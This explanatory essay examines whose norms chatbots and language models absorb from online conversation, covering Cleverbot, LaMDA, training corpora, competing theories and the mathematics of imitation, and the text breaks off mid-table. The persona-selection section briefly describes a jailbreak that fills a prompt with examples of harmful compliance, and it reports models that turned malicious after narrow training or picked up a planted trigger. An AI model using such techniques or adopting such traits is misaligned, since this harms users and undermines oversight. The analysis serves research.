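# What values a model absorbs by imitating online conversation

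## How machines have learned to talk from public conversation

A conversational system is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. For about thirty years, developers have built such systems by collecting what people write in chat windows, on forums and on social media, and having a program imitate the replies. They don't have to write rules for every situation, because the text already contains millions of examples of how people answer a greeting or a request for help.

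The same text contains examples of how people treat each other. A reply can agree, object, mock the person asking, or treat one political position as obvious and another as strange. A program that reproduces replies will reproduce some of these habits, whether or not its developers wanted them. Whose habits it reproduces depends on who wrote the text and on how platforms and developers later changed the text and the program.

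### Returning a stored reply

A retrieval-based chatbot composes nothing. It keeps a store of past messages, each paired with the reply a person gave to it, and it answers a new message by finding a similar old one and returning that person's reply. The British programmer Rollo Carpenter created the best-known example, Cleverbot, which began learning from visitors online in 1996 under the name Jabberwacky. (Microsoft's XiaoIce and Tay later drew on users' conversation as well.)

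*Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by Existor, the company that runs Cleverbot, describes how the program learns, starting from an empty database. A user types "hello". The program stores this as a way to open a conversation and, having nothing else to choose from, sends it back. The user answers "how are you?", and the program stores that as something people write after "hello". Once the database is large enough to offer a choice, the program looks for the past conversations that overlap most with the whole of the current one, comparing entire lines of text millions of times for each reply. Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* quotes Carpenter as saying that perhaps tens of thousands of people have answered "how are you?" before, and that the program must find the most suitable of their answers.

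"Most suitable" needs a definition, and here a research system is more explicit than Cleverbot. Ji, Lu and Li (2014), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, built a chatbot on 618,104 post-comment pairs from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. Fast measures of word overlap first fetch a short list of candidates. Slower models then score each candidate on several features, such as how closely the old post resembles the new message, or whether the words belong together (the model learns, for instance, that "Italy" in a post goes with "Sicily" in a comment). Finally the system adds up the scores:

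score(q, (p, r)) = Σᵢ ωᵢ Φᵢ(q, (p, r))

In this formula, q is the new message, p is an old post, and r is a comment a person left under that post. Each Φᵢ is a feature score, and ωᵢ is its weight. The system returns the comment r with the highest total.

The weights come from human judgment. Labelers marked 12,402 comments as suitable or unsuitable replies to 422 messages, and the basic test was whether a comment could pass for a real comment on that message. It had to be relevant, consistent with the message and the right kind of response (for example, a question calls for an answer, not a command). The test did not cover whether the reply was kind or fair. By this standard, the system's top choice was suitable 64 percent of the time.

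Later systems handled longer exchanges better. *Sequential Matching Network*, for example, describes a 2016 design that picks the five most distinctive keywords from earlier turns and adds them to the latest message before searching. These systems still had the basic limitation of retrieval models, which give fluent replies but can only choose them from a fixed set of candidates, as the survey *Unstructured Text Enhanced Open-domain Dialogue System* (2024) notes.

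The store therefore matters a great deal, and neither was a sample of the public. Ji and colleagues started with ten language processing researchers who were active on Weibo, followed their connections to 3,200 users, mostly professors, researchers and students, and collected two months of their posts and the comments on them. One post describes a sunset in Hawaii over a glass of wine. Some commenters wish the author well, one asks to come along next time, and one tells him to stop showing off because the rest of them are still coding in the lab. All of these are acceptable replies among colleagues, though a stranger might take the last one differently.

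According to Existor, over 60 percent of Cleverbot's visitors in September 2015 were between 18 and 24, on a measure that excluded anyone under 18. English and Spanish each accounted for a little under 29 percent of use. The program was choosing its replies from 279 million of the seven or eight billion interactions since 1996. The company had cut the rest partly for speed, but its filters also favored longer, less repetitive lines and largely banned swearing and explicit sexual references, using word lists that were more complete in English than in most other languages. Existor observes that some visitors swear at Cleverbot, flirt with it or type nonsense, and counts all of this as valid human response. Because these visitors were talking to a machine, what they wrote may be a poor guide to how people treat each other.

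### Predicting the next word

A generative model writes its reply one word at a time. Early generative models learned from the same kind of material as the retrieval systems. *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation* (2015), for example, describes one trained on about 4.4 million post-response pairs from Weibo, with roughly twenty responses for every post.

During training, the model receives the beginning of a text and predicts what follows by assigning a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually follows more probable, and repeats this across the whole corpus, the body of text used for training. To reply, the model treats the conversation so far as the beginning of a text and continues it. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities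 of its words, each given everything before it.

Existor trained a recurrent neural network (RNN) on 7.5 million rows of Cleverbot's English logs. When a user told the model that it was an RNN, its most probable reply was "no i'm not." If the published scores are natural logarithms, this reply had a probability of about 12 percent, compared with about 4 percent for "my name is cleverbot" and about 1 percent for "you are very clever." The denial was false, but it is what a person would write when called a machine, and the logs probably contain many such exchanges. A generative model can also produce sentences that nobody in its corpus wrote, so its replies are harder to trace to a person than Cleverbot's are.

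Today's assistants first go through this kind of training in pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The result is called a base model. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's report on a dialogue model of the same name, describes an early version of this two-part process. Google pretrained the model on 1.56 trillion words. Paid crowdworkers then held about 14,000 conversations with it, and others rated its replies for quality and for violations of Google's safety objectives.

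The model learned to predict those ratings. When it replied to a user, it generated several candidates, discarded any whose predicted safety rating was too low, and ranked the rest by a weighted sum in which making sense counted three times as much as being specific or being interesting. A retrieval chatbot ranks replies in a similar way, but this model wrote the candidates itself, and the raters considered more than whether a reply could pass for human. Google also used the predicted ratings to filter 2.5 million turns of public conversation down to 800,000, then trained the model further on those.

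Training now involves more steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of fully open models, describes building a base model by pretraining on general text, "midtraining" on a smaller and more selective mix, and then extending the model to long documents. Post-training then uses example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Training the base model takes over 90 percent of the computing, but a small stage can still change behavior a good deal.

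### Norms, values and stances

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, such as whether to object to an insult. A value is a consideration a speaker gives weight to, such as freedom or loyalty, as shown in what the speaker says or chooses. Saying that a model has values, in this sense, makes no claim about an inner life. The narrower term "stance" refers to whether a statement supports, opposes or stays neutral toward another statement or a policy. Suppose someone on a forum insults a striking worker. If the forum's members expect bystanders to step in, that expectation is a norm. A reply that backs the insult takes a supportive stance toward it. If the writer of the reply complains that strikers let their colleagues down, the writer is giving weight to loyalty, which is a value.

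Researchers can only observe a model's output. They can check whether it agrees with a statement, whether it refuses a request, which option it picks when it has to choose, and how it answers survey questions that people have also answered. Later work used the first of these measures, counting how often Microsoft's DialoGPT agreed with offensive comments. Different measures can give different results, so a model may pick the tolerant option in a questionnaire and still agree with a rude remark in conversation.

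*LaMDA* gives unusually direct examples because it prints the base model's and the post-trained model's replies to the same questions. Asked how to get rid of homeless people, the base model replied "Send them off to war!" The post-trained model objected to the premise and suggested offering help. Asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the base model began with "Of course" and then explained why the answer might be no, while the post-trained model gave a plain yes. Asked how to poison a girlfriend, the base model discussed how hard poisoning is to prove, while the post-trained model told the user not to do it.

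When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the base model answered "Why was it removed?" This would fit well under a deleted forum post, but it makes little sense as an opinion on terrorism. A base model continues a text, so what looks like a stance may be a guess about what kind of page the text came from.

Google selected these examples, so they illustrate kinds of behavior but are weak evidence of how common each kind is. The report's overall figures are less striking. On a test set of conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad replies, raters judged 88 percent of the largest base model's replies safe, compared with 95.2 percent after post-training.

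### How much conversation goes into training

Google's Meena, a dialogue model from 2020, learned only from conversation, 40 billion words of it. LaMDA's developers added other kinds of text in 2022 but kept half of the mix as conversation to make the model better at dialogue. PaLM, also from 2022, was a general-purpose language model, but conversation made up half of its training text too, according to *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), which analyzed that text to learn how the model came to translate. The table compares LaMDA and PaLM with Dolma 3 Mix, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3. A token is a word or a piece of one.

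| | LaMDA (2022) | PaLM (2022) | Dolma 3 Mix (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.56 trillion words | 780 billion tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Labeled as conversation | 50% (public forums) | 50% (social media) | no such category |
| General web pages | 25% | 27% | 76.1% |
| Books, papers and mathematics pages | none listed | 13% | 17% |
| Code and programming sites | 12.5% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Wikipedia | 12.5% | 4% | 0.04% (with Wikibooks) |
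| News | none listed | 1% | none listed |
| Source | *LaMDA* | Briakou and colleagues | *Olmo 3* |

The corpus in the last column does contain conversation, because a general crawl of the web picks up forum threads and comment sections along with other pages. Their share is not on record, but it could be measured. *Organize the Web* (2025) introduced a tool that sorts web text by format as well as by topic, though Olmo's developers used it only for topics.

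Olmo's midtraining mix explicitly includes conversation, though in a changed form. The developers took posts and comments from academically relevant sections of Reddit and had another language model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite them as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9 percent of the 100 billion tokens in that stage. The rewriting keeps much of what the commenters knew but presumably loses most of how they spoke to one another, which is the part that conveys norms.

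Some forum owners now charge for their users' conversation, and in 2026 the terms are unsettled. In July, Reddit was debating whether to renew its $60 million agreement with Google because AI answers in search results were reducing its traffic, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google por culpa de la IA* (2026). Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, was by then complaining publicly, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026). Reddit's next earnings report contained no new licensing agreement with an AI company, and its shares fell 21 percent, their worst fall ever, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Investors evidently care more about these agreements than current revenue would explain, since Reddit earns most of its money from advertising and had sales of $805 million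 in the second quarter alone. If an agreement lapses, existing models keep what they learned from the forum, but later models may learn from different speakers.

### Four meanings of "average"

People often say that a model trained on such text reflects "the average of online conversation", a phrase with at least four possible meanings that can differ widely.

An invented town of 10,000 people has one local forum. A thousand residents read it, and a hundred of those readers also comment. Ten of the commenters think newcomers who make mistakes deserve mockery, and each writes 90 comments expressing that view. The other ninety commenters disagree and write one comment each. In a survey, 250 of the thousand readers and 1,500 of all 10,000 residents approve of the mockery.

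- **The average comment** is hostile: 900 of the 990 comments, or 91 percent, approve of mocking newcomers.
- **The average commenter** is not, since only 10 percent of the people who write on the forum approve.
- **The average reader** includes the 900 people who read without writing. Approval among all readers is 25 percent.
- **The average person** includes the 9,000 residents who never open the forum, and approval in the town is 15 percent.

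A system that imitates the forum's text without correction starts from the average comment, weighted by length, because next-word training counts words rather than comments. Long conversations similarly carry more weight in real logs. In Cleverbot's unfiltered data, the mean conversation has 45 interactions, while Existor estimates the median at only 23. The shorter half of the conversations can therefore supply at most about a quarter of the interactions.

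Researchers can work out what the average commenter is like from a corpus only if it still includes user names, so that they can count each person once. The corpus contains nothing from people who read without commenting or who stay away entirely, so researchers have to ask those people what they think.

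## Four views of whose norms a model learns

In the invented town, most comments on the forum express approval of mocking newcomers, but few of the people who write there, read there or live nearby approve of it. A model trained on that forum could pick up the hostility, because hostile comments fill most of the page. It could instead learn both kinds of commenter and imitate whichever kind fits the conversation. A moderator might have deleted the insults before anyone collected the text, or the developer might later train the model to be polite to everyone.

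Researchers have offered each of these views to explain how real models acquire their norms. The views have no standard names. "Majority view", "repertoire view", "gatekeeper view" and "later-training view" refer to arguments, and only loosely to groups of people, because some writers hold more than one view.

### The majority view

On the majority view, a model takes on the norms of whoever posts most. "Majority" here means most of the text, so ten prolific commenters can outweigh everyone else on a town forum.

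*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of this view. It argues that size doesn't guarantee diversity, so a very large sample of the web may not represent everyone's outlook fairly, even if anyone can write there. If one group writes ten times as much as another, making the corpus a hundred times larger won't change that ratio.

Their main example is GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, whose developers collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Young men therefore strongly influenced what went into the corpus, including pages they hadn't written. Wikipedia, another common source, also skews male. In surveys, only 8.8 to 15 percent of its editors were women or girls.

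According to Bender and colleagues, these imbalances reinforce themselves. People who face harassment on a platform post less or leave, and those who stay shape it further to suit themselves. The people who leave may set up a site elsewhere, but crawlers, the programs that collect web pages by following links, are less likely to find sites that few others link to, such as blogs where older people discuss age discrimination. Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training text than in the population.

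A corpus also goes out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote new articles about past police shootings and revised old ones. A model trained before these edits would have learned the older account, and retraining is expensive. Bender and colleagues call this problem "value-lock". The problem is worse for movements the press ignores, because their way of describing events may never reach the corpus.

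In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) extend the argument from the text to the training method. They argue that next-word prediction itself favors common continuations over unusual ones, which makes a model's output narrower than its corpus. They add that the output narrows toward the norms of English-speaking and well-off people in the richer countries, rather than toward a neutral center. The claim about prediction needs some care, because training rewards a model for matching the proportions in its text, and a preference for the most common reply can come instead from how a system chooses among possible replies.

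Sourati and colleagues also doubt the usual remedies. They report that when a user asks a model to answer as a member of some group, it often gives the group's average opinion or an outsider's stereotype of the group. They think post-training mostly changes surface wording. People who write with a model's help begin to write like the model, and their writing ends up in later training text. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) describes a more direct version of this loop, in which models train on the output of earlier models. Rare material gets lost or corrupted, and already common viewpoints probably take up more of the corpus with each generation.

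If the majority view is right, a model trained on the town's forum and not trained further will favor mocking newcomers about nine times in ten. Adding comments from different people will lower that rate, but not adding ten more years of comments from the same people.

### The repertoire view

Holders of the repertoire view think that good prediction requires more than knowing what is common. If a commenter has been mocking newcomers all afternoon, a reader can predict the next comment better by working out what kind of person is writing than by guessing the forum's average. On this view, a model learns many kinds of speaker for the same reason, and the context determines which one it imitates.

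*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles, and every article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote each one.

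The trained network then generated articles. Of these, 31 percent were consistent with an A author, 33 percent with a B author, and the remaining 36 percent only with an O author. This is close to the original division into thirds. If the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap, a network that drew every statement at random from the pooled encyclopedia would take all its statements from one set in only about one article in 500.

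Andreas could also identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. Setting the network's starting state to the average for A articles made it produce A-type text 89 percent of the time. The network can imitate an author who believes either set of statements, though the network as a whole believes neither.

Real text is messier than this. In one of the paper's examples, a narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and a version of GPT-3 continues that she always made it for them as a child. No coherent author would write this, so the model evidently had only a weak sense of who was speaking.

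Product reviews offer a more realistic case, because reviewers disagree with each other but each is usually consistent. In an experiment that Andreas reviews, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favorable, and it predicted the ratings with 92 percent accuracy. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value. The network had learned both attitudes, whereas a system that averaged them might have learned only a lukewarm one.

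The disagreement with the majority view is clearest for rare opinions. Andreas imagines a text that asserts that rutabagas are sentient. Very few people believe this, but a model continuing the text must predict what else such a person would say. Once the context shows what kind of person is speaking, the rarity of the belief no longer makes the model less likely to express it. In principle, ten unusual people in a corpus of millions could supply the norms for a whole conversation.

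*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the idea to chatbots. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by placing a hidden introduction before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script in that role. But it has no complete character fixed beforehand, and the paper compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer has not chosen an object in advance.

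In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks the chatbot to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. The chatbot's character works similarly, since each turn of the conversation rules out some characters and leaves many others possible. These characters come from the training corpus, which includes novels and screenplays as well as real people's writing.

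Shanahan and colleagues argue that a base model can play agreeable and disagreeable characters and has no authentic voice underneath. A user can therefore lead a chatbot into making threats by steering the conversation toward a character who would make them, but on this account the threats don't reveal what the model is really like. If they are right, we can't say whose norms the model has without specifying the conversation.

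### How post-training could select a speaker

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss the assistants that people use. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistants, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. They propose predicting the system's behavior by asking what this character would do.

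The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a developer trains the model to answer message x with reply y. Personas that would probably have given that reply gain weight, and personas that would have replied differently lose it. In the ideal case, the change follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

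new weight of p ∝ old weight of p × P(y | x, p)

Here p is a persona, and P(y | x, p) is the probability that this persona would answer x with y. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

In the town's forum, the mockers start with ten times the weight of the welcoming commenters because they wrote ten times as many comments. Suppose a welcoming commenter would give a certain polite answer 95 percent of the time and a mocker 5 percent of the time. One polite training example cuts the mockers' share of the weight from 91 percent to about a third, and a second cuts it to under 3 percent.

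The model can still imitate the mockers, though. If a user opens a conversation with two rude exchanges that are equally strong evidence in the other direction, the mockers' share returns to 91 percent. Marks and colleagues similarly explain a known way around safety training, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. In their account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant is someone who complies.

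The account is most persuasive when narrow training has broad effects. A model trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm humans. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states. These results make sense if training changed the model's estimate of who was speaking. They would be harder to explain if the models had learned only about code and birds.

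A further experiment supports this reading. When the users' messages explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code does not have the broad effect. Someone who supplies insecure code on request is just following instructions, so the example is no longer evidence of malice.

A developer who rewards one habit can therefore bring in the rest of a character's traits. The character may even come from text unrelated to assistants. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training a model only on third-person stories about human characters. In one version, helpful and friendly characters talk about crows in response to a trigger, and the Assistant, which resembles them, picks up the habit.

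Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and one of their own tests complicates it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message with the result, and it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually chose the two tasks about equally often. The post-trained model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had spread beyond the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. That is possible, but it suggests that post-training does more than choose a speaker.

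Choosing a helpful assistant also leaves many of its values undecided. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, imagine two assistants that are equally helpful and harmless but differ on whether human nature is good or selfish. When a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly, one assistant encourages forgiveness and the other advises caution. Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose that a persona is only part of a broader worldview, which includes assumptions about whether the world is safe and what people are like. If so, someone could know which persona a developer selected and still not know where much of its advice came from.

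### The gatekeeper view

A model can imitate only the text that survives until training. On the gatekeeper view, it mainly learns the norms of the people who decide what survives. Platforms, their volunteers and states moderate material by removing, ranking or banning it before anyone collects it. Model developers then filter what they have collected by removing some of the text.

The argument for this view is that moderators have more leverage than posters. A poster adds one comment at a time, while a removal rule applies to every comment. If the town's moderator deletes the 900 comments in favor of mockery before a developer arrives, leaving the 90 that oppose it, the share in favor falls from 91 percent to zero, although nobody in the town has changed their mind. A moderator who liked mockery could delete the 90 opposing comments instead.

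Bender and colleagues give several real examples, although they use them to argue more broadly about dominant viewpoints. One concerns the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text. Its developers discarded every page that contained any word from a list of about 400 obscene or offensive terms, most of them related to sex. This probably removed much pornography and some hate speech. It also removed pages from communities where gay and transgender people use some of the same words about themselves, and pages where people reclaim slurs. A short, easily applied list thus reduced the influence of people who had written a lot.

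OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The company trained it to pick out pages similar to Wikipedia, a collection of books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier removed a lot of unintelligible text, but in 2021 Bender and colleagues noted that nobody had measured what else it removed. A page could be excluded simply for not resembling the pages Reddit users share, so those users helped determine, presumably without knowing it, whose writing GPT-3 learned from.

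Moderation can have similar effects before the data is collected. Bender and colleagues cite documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the people who sent them. Someone who holds the majority view would say that the victims stopped posting, while someone who holds the gatekeeper view would point out that the platform made them stop, and that the same users would have left a different record if it had decided differently.

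States can act as gatekeepers for an entire language by censoring what people write or by filling the web with their own press. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) studied 19 models from several parts of the world. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in the official United Nations languages it supported, then had the same model rate how favorable each description was. The ratings varied with both the language of the question and the region where developers built the model.

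Buyl and colleagues suggest that a region could have this effect by influencing which texts developers choose, which languages a model supports, and what local law or custom allows it to output. YandexGPT, for instance, supports only Russian and English, so its corpus may contain a larger share of Russian text than that of a model covering more languages. The researchers say that people outside the companies can't easily separate these causes. Their results therefore fit the gatekeeper view, but not only that view, because rules about a model's output can also take effect after pretraining.

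*Epistemic Subordination* (2026), a work on generative AI and the diversity of viewpoints, describes minority frameworks as "not censored but absorbed", meaning that they are present in the training data but subordinate in the output. Changing the filters should restore norms that filtering removed, but it will achieve little if the text is already in the corpus and other text outweighs it. Free speech law has the same limitation, because it protects a person's right to enter public debate but does not give that person's views any weight in a model.

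### The later-training view

On the later-training view, conversation teaches a model language, a great deal about the world, and what many kinds of conduct look like, but post-training sets the values of the model that people use. Its norms come from the people who write example answers, the people who compare answers and pick the better one, and the developers who write principles for it to follow.

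LaMDA's replies before and after post-training are a simple illustration. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) provides a broader one, comparing nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American survey respondents overall and in 60 demographic groups. Models tuned with human feedback were closer than the base models to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One tuned model, text-davinci-003, expressed over 99 percent approval of Joe Biden. No group that large is so united, so the model was exaggerating the dominant opinion of the people it resembled.

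The same work describes models as shaped by internet users, crowdworkers and designers, so it doesn't attribute everything to post-training. Every model in the comparison, with or without feedback tuning, poorly represented people aged 65 and over, Mormons and widowed people. Post-training apparently moved the models away from some groups and toward others, but still left these three poorly represented.

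Another argument for the later-training view is that an assistant needs some norms that few people have ever expressed. Marks and colleagues' examples are being comfortable with being turned off, coordinating with many copies of oneself, and being unsure about one's own nature. Forum users rarely discuss these things from personal experience, and AI characters in fiction are often bad role models. Anthropic has therefore written a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. Marks and colleagues see it partly as an attempt to create a new kind of persona that post-training can bring out. If this works, the norms belong to the document's writers more than to anyone in the original conversations.

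Differences between companies also suggest that developers' decisions shape a model's values. Buyl and colleagues found significant differences on progressive values among models made in the United States. Their developers presumably drew on much the same English-language web, so differences in who posts are an unlikely explanation. Filtering and post-training, which developers control, could each account for some of the gap.

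However, developers may not intend everything they teach. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a psychological questionnaire about the world to a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and to its post-trained version. The base model rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, while the post-trained model gave significantly lower ratings on all three. Eight assistants from six developers also averaged lower than people. The direct comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that post-training can change a model's general outlook as well as its manners. Meta, which made Llama, probably did not intend to make the model's outlook more negative. A defender of the later-training view can accept this result, but only by claiming that post-training determines a model's values, which is a weaker claim than that developers choose them.

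### Where the views part

The views lead to different predictions about what happens when someone changes one part of the process. The table lists predictions for the plain version of each view, and individual writers would qualify some of them.

| Question | Majority view | Repertoire view | Gatekeeper view | Later-training view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does imitation yield an average or a choice of speaker? | The dominant norm, in most contexts | A choice, which the context makes | Either, within the text that remains | Mainly the assistant that developers trained |
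| Does changing who posts change the model? | Yes, roughly in line with how much they write | It changes the default and adds or removes speakers | Only if the new text gets past the gatekeepers | Little, once post-training is complete |
| Does changing what is removed change the model? | Only if it alters who dominates | Mainly if a kind of speaker disappears | Yes, and strongly | Little, if post-training stays the same |
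| Does changing the language change the model? | Yes, toward those who write most in that language | Yes, because language is a clue to the speaker | Yes, toward whoever controls text in that language | Little, where post-training covers the language |
| Do the differences survive post-training? | Yes, under a more polite surface | Yes, as speakers that a context can bring back | Yes, because removed text leaves gaps | Mostly not |

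The question about averages is hard to test because a model that gives everyone the same answer might have learned only the dominant norm, or it might be able to imitate many kinds of speakers but have no indication of which to imitate. Researchers therefore have to vary the context. If a few lines written in a small group's style bring out that group's norms in detail, the result supports the repertoire view. If they bring out only a stereotype, or the majority's opinions in the group's style, the result supports the view of Sourati and colleagues.

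The cleanest way to test the effects of posting and removal is to train several models that differ only in their training text. A researcher could change the writers and the filter one at a time. Comparing finished products from different companies is much cheaper, but the companies differ in many ways at once, a problem Buyl and colleagues ran into. Comparing languages has the same problem, because switching from English to Russian changes who is writing, who is censoring and how much post-training the model has had.

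Post-training allows a similar test. Two developers could start from the same base model and teach it different principles, or one developer could give the same post-training to base models that had learned from different forums. If the later-training view is right, the models should end up with different norms in the first experiment and the same norms in the second. If the majority view is right, the models in both experiments should still show the norms of their original forums, particularly in situations that the post-training examples didn't cover.

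### Which views can be true together

Posting, gatekeeping, imitation and further training by developers could each affect which norms a model learns, so much of the disagreement is about the size of each effect. The majority and gatekeeper views are especially compatible. Bender and colleagues describe unequal participation, moderation, crawling and filtering as steps in a single process, each of which favors viewpoints that were already dominant. The two views differ when a gatekeeper works against the people who post most, as the moderator in the town does by deleting the mockers' comments.

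The majority and repertoire views can both be partly right. A model may learn to imitate many kinds of speakers but default to the most common kind when the context gives little information. It would then give the majority's answer to a vague question, but could give almost anyone's answer if the question included enough detail. However, for the same model and the same small group, context cannot both recover the group's norms faithfully and yield only the group's average or a caricature.

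The repertoire and later-training views are also compatible, and the persona selection account combines them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes that account as one in which post-training makes the assistant persona more likely but doesn't eliminate the others. Developers would then decide which persona users normally meet, while the corpus would determine which personas exist and which traits come with each. A developer who trains a model to be patient and polite might also give it the opinions that patient, polite people usually express in the corpus.

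The views disagree most about how deeply post-training changes a model. Sourati and colleagues think it mostly affects the surface, but a strong version of the later-training view is true only if post-training sets the values themselves. Marks and colleagues find mixed evidence on the related question of whether post-training teaches a model anything new or only draws out what it already has. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

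The answer may also change over time. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to learn behavior that no persona in the corpus had. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but by the end of the year they had not found their account any less useful.

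## What imitating many people at once produces

The majority and repertoire views disagree about what a model takes from a crowd of writers. Part of that disagreement is mathematical, and researchers who study behavior cloning, often in robots and games, have largely worked it out. Behavior cloning means training a system to predict what demonstrators did in each situation, with no separate measure of whether those actions were good. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-word training is a special case, where the situation is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the demonstrators are all the people who wrote the corpus.

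### How training recovers the mixture

During training, a model incurs a penalty for every reply in the corpus. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply a person actually wrote, so it is small when the model expected that reply and large when it didn't. The average penalty over many replies to the same message is the cross-entropy:

L(q) = − Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x)

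Here x is the context, y is a reply, p is how often people give that reply, and q is the probability the model assigns to it. The sum runs over all possible replies. Cross-entropy equals the uncertainty in people's replies, which no model can remove, plus a measure of the gap between q and p. That measure is never negative and is zero only when q and p are identical, so the model with the lowest possible cross-entropy reproduces the real frequencies.

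Training a model to imitate comments does not reward it for exaggerating the majority view. In the invented town, 900 of the forum's 990 comments approve of mocking newcomers. A model that assigns approval a probability of 91 percent has an average penalty of 0.30, using natural logarithms. The penalty rises to 0.43 if the model assigns 99 percent, because it is then badly wrong about the remaining comments, and to 0.69 if it assigns 50 percent.

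If several people wrote the replies, the real frequencies are a mixture of their habits. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start with the simplest case, in which each of k people is equally likely to answer any message:

p(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ pᵢ(y | x)

Each pᵢ describes how one person tends to reply, and the model learns the plain average of these distributions. Real corpora are less even. A lawyer is more likely than other people to comment on a question of law, to use an example from Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. The general formula therefore gives each author a weight that depends on the context:

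p(reply | context) = Σ p(author | context) × p(reply | author, context)

The sum now runs over authors, each weighted by p(author | context), the probability that they are writing the reply. If the context gives no information about who is writing, each author's weight is their share of the corpus, as in the majority view. If the context identifies the author, that person gets nearly all the weight, as in the repertoire view.

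The everyday idea of an average, something in the middle, fits a different training objective from the one used for language models. When actions are numbers, such as the angles of a robot's joints, developers can penalize the squared distance between the predicted action and the real one, which makes the mean of the demonstrators' actions the best prediction. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, explain why this can go wrong. A robot arm can often reach the same point with its joints in two quite different positions, and a command halfway between the two, which no demonstrator gave, may not reach the point at all. Language models avoid this problem because they assign probabilities to separate words, so a model trained on equal amounts of praise and abuse will produce each about half the time.

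All of this assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. In practice, cloned systems can lose part of the mixture. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that robots trained on a varied demonstrator often concentrate on a single way of acting in each situation. It attributes this to the datasets, which pair each recorded situation with only the one sequence of actions the demonstrator happened to take.

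Conversation has the same problem to some degree. The Weibo corpus with about twenty responses to every post shows the spread of opinion directly, but a point deep in a long thread usually has one reply, so a model can learn about the alternatives only from similar threads. Robotics offers limited guidance on how serious this is, because almost any message in a conversation has several acceptable replies, while Datres and colleagues found few situations with several distinct valid actions in the standard simulated benchmarks. Simple regression did about as well on those benchmarks as methods designed to preserve variety.

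### Three groups and an insult

Suppose someone on a forum insults another user, and three groups of people write all the replies. A member of any group can join in, object, or ignore the insult and carry on with the topic. For simplicity, each of these counts as one reply.

| | Share of replies | Joins in | Objects | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Group B | 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
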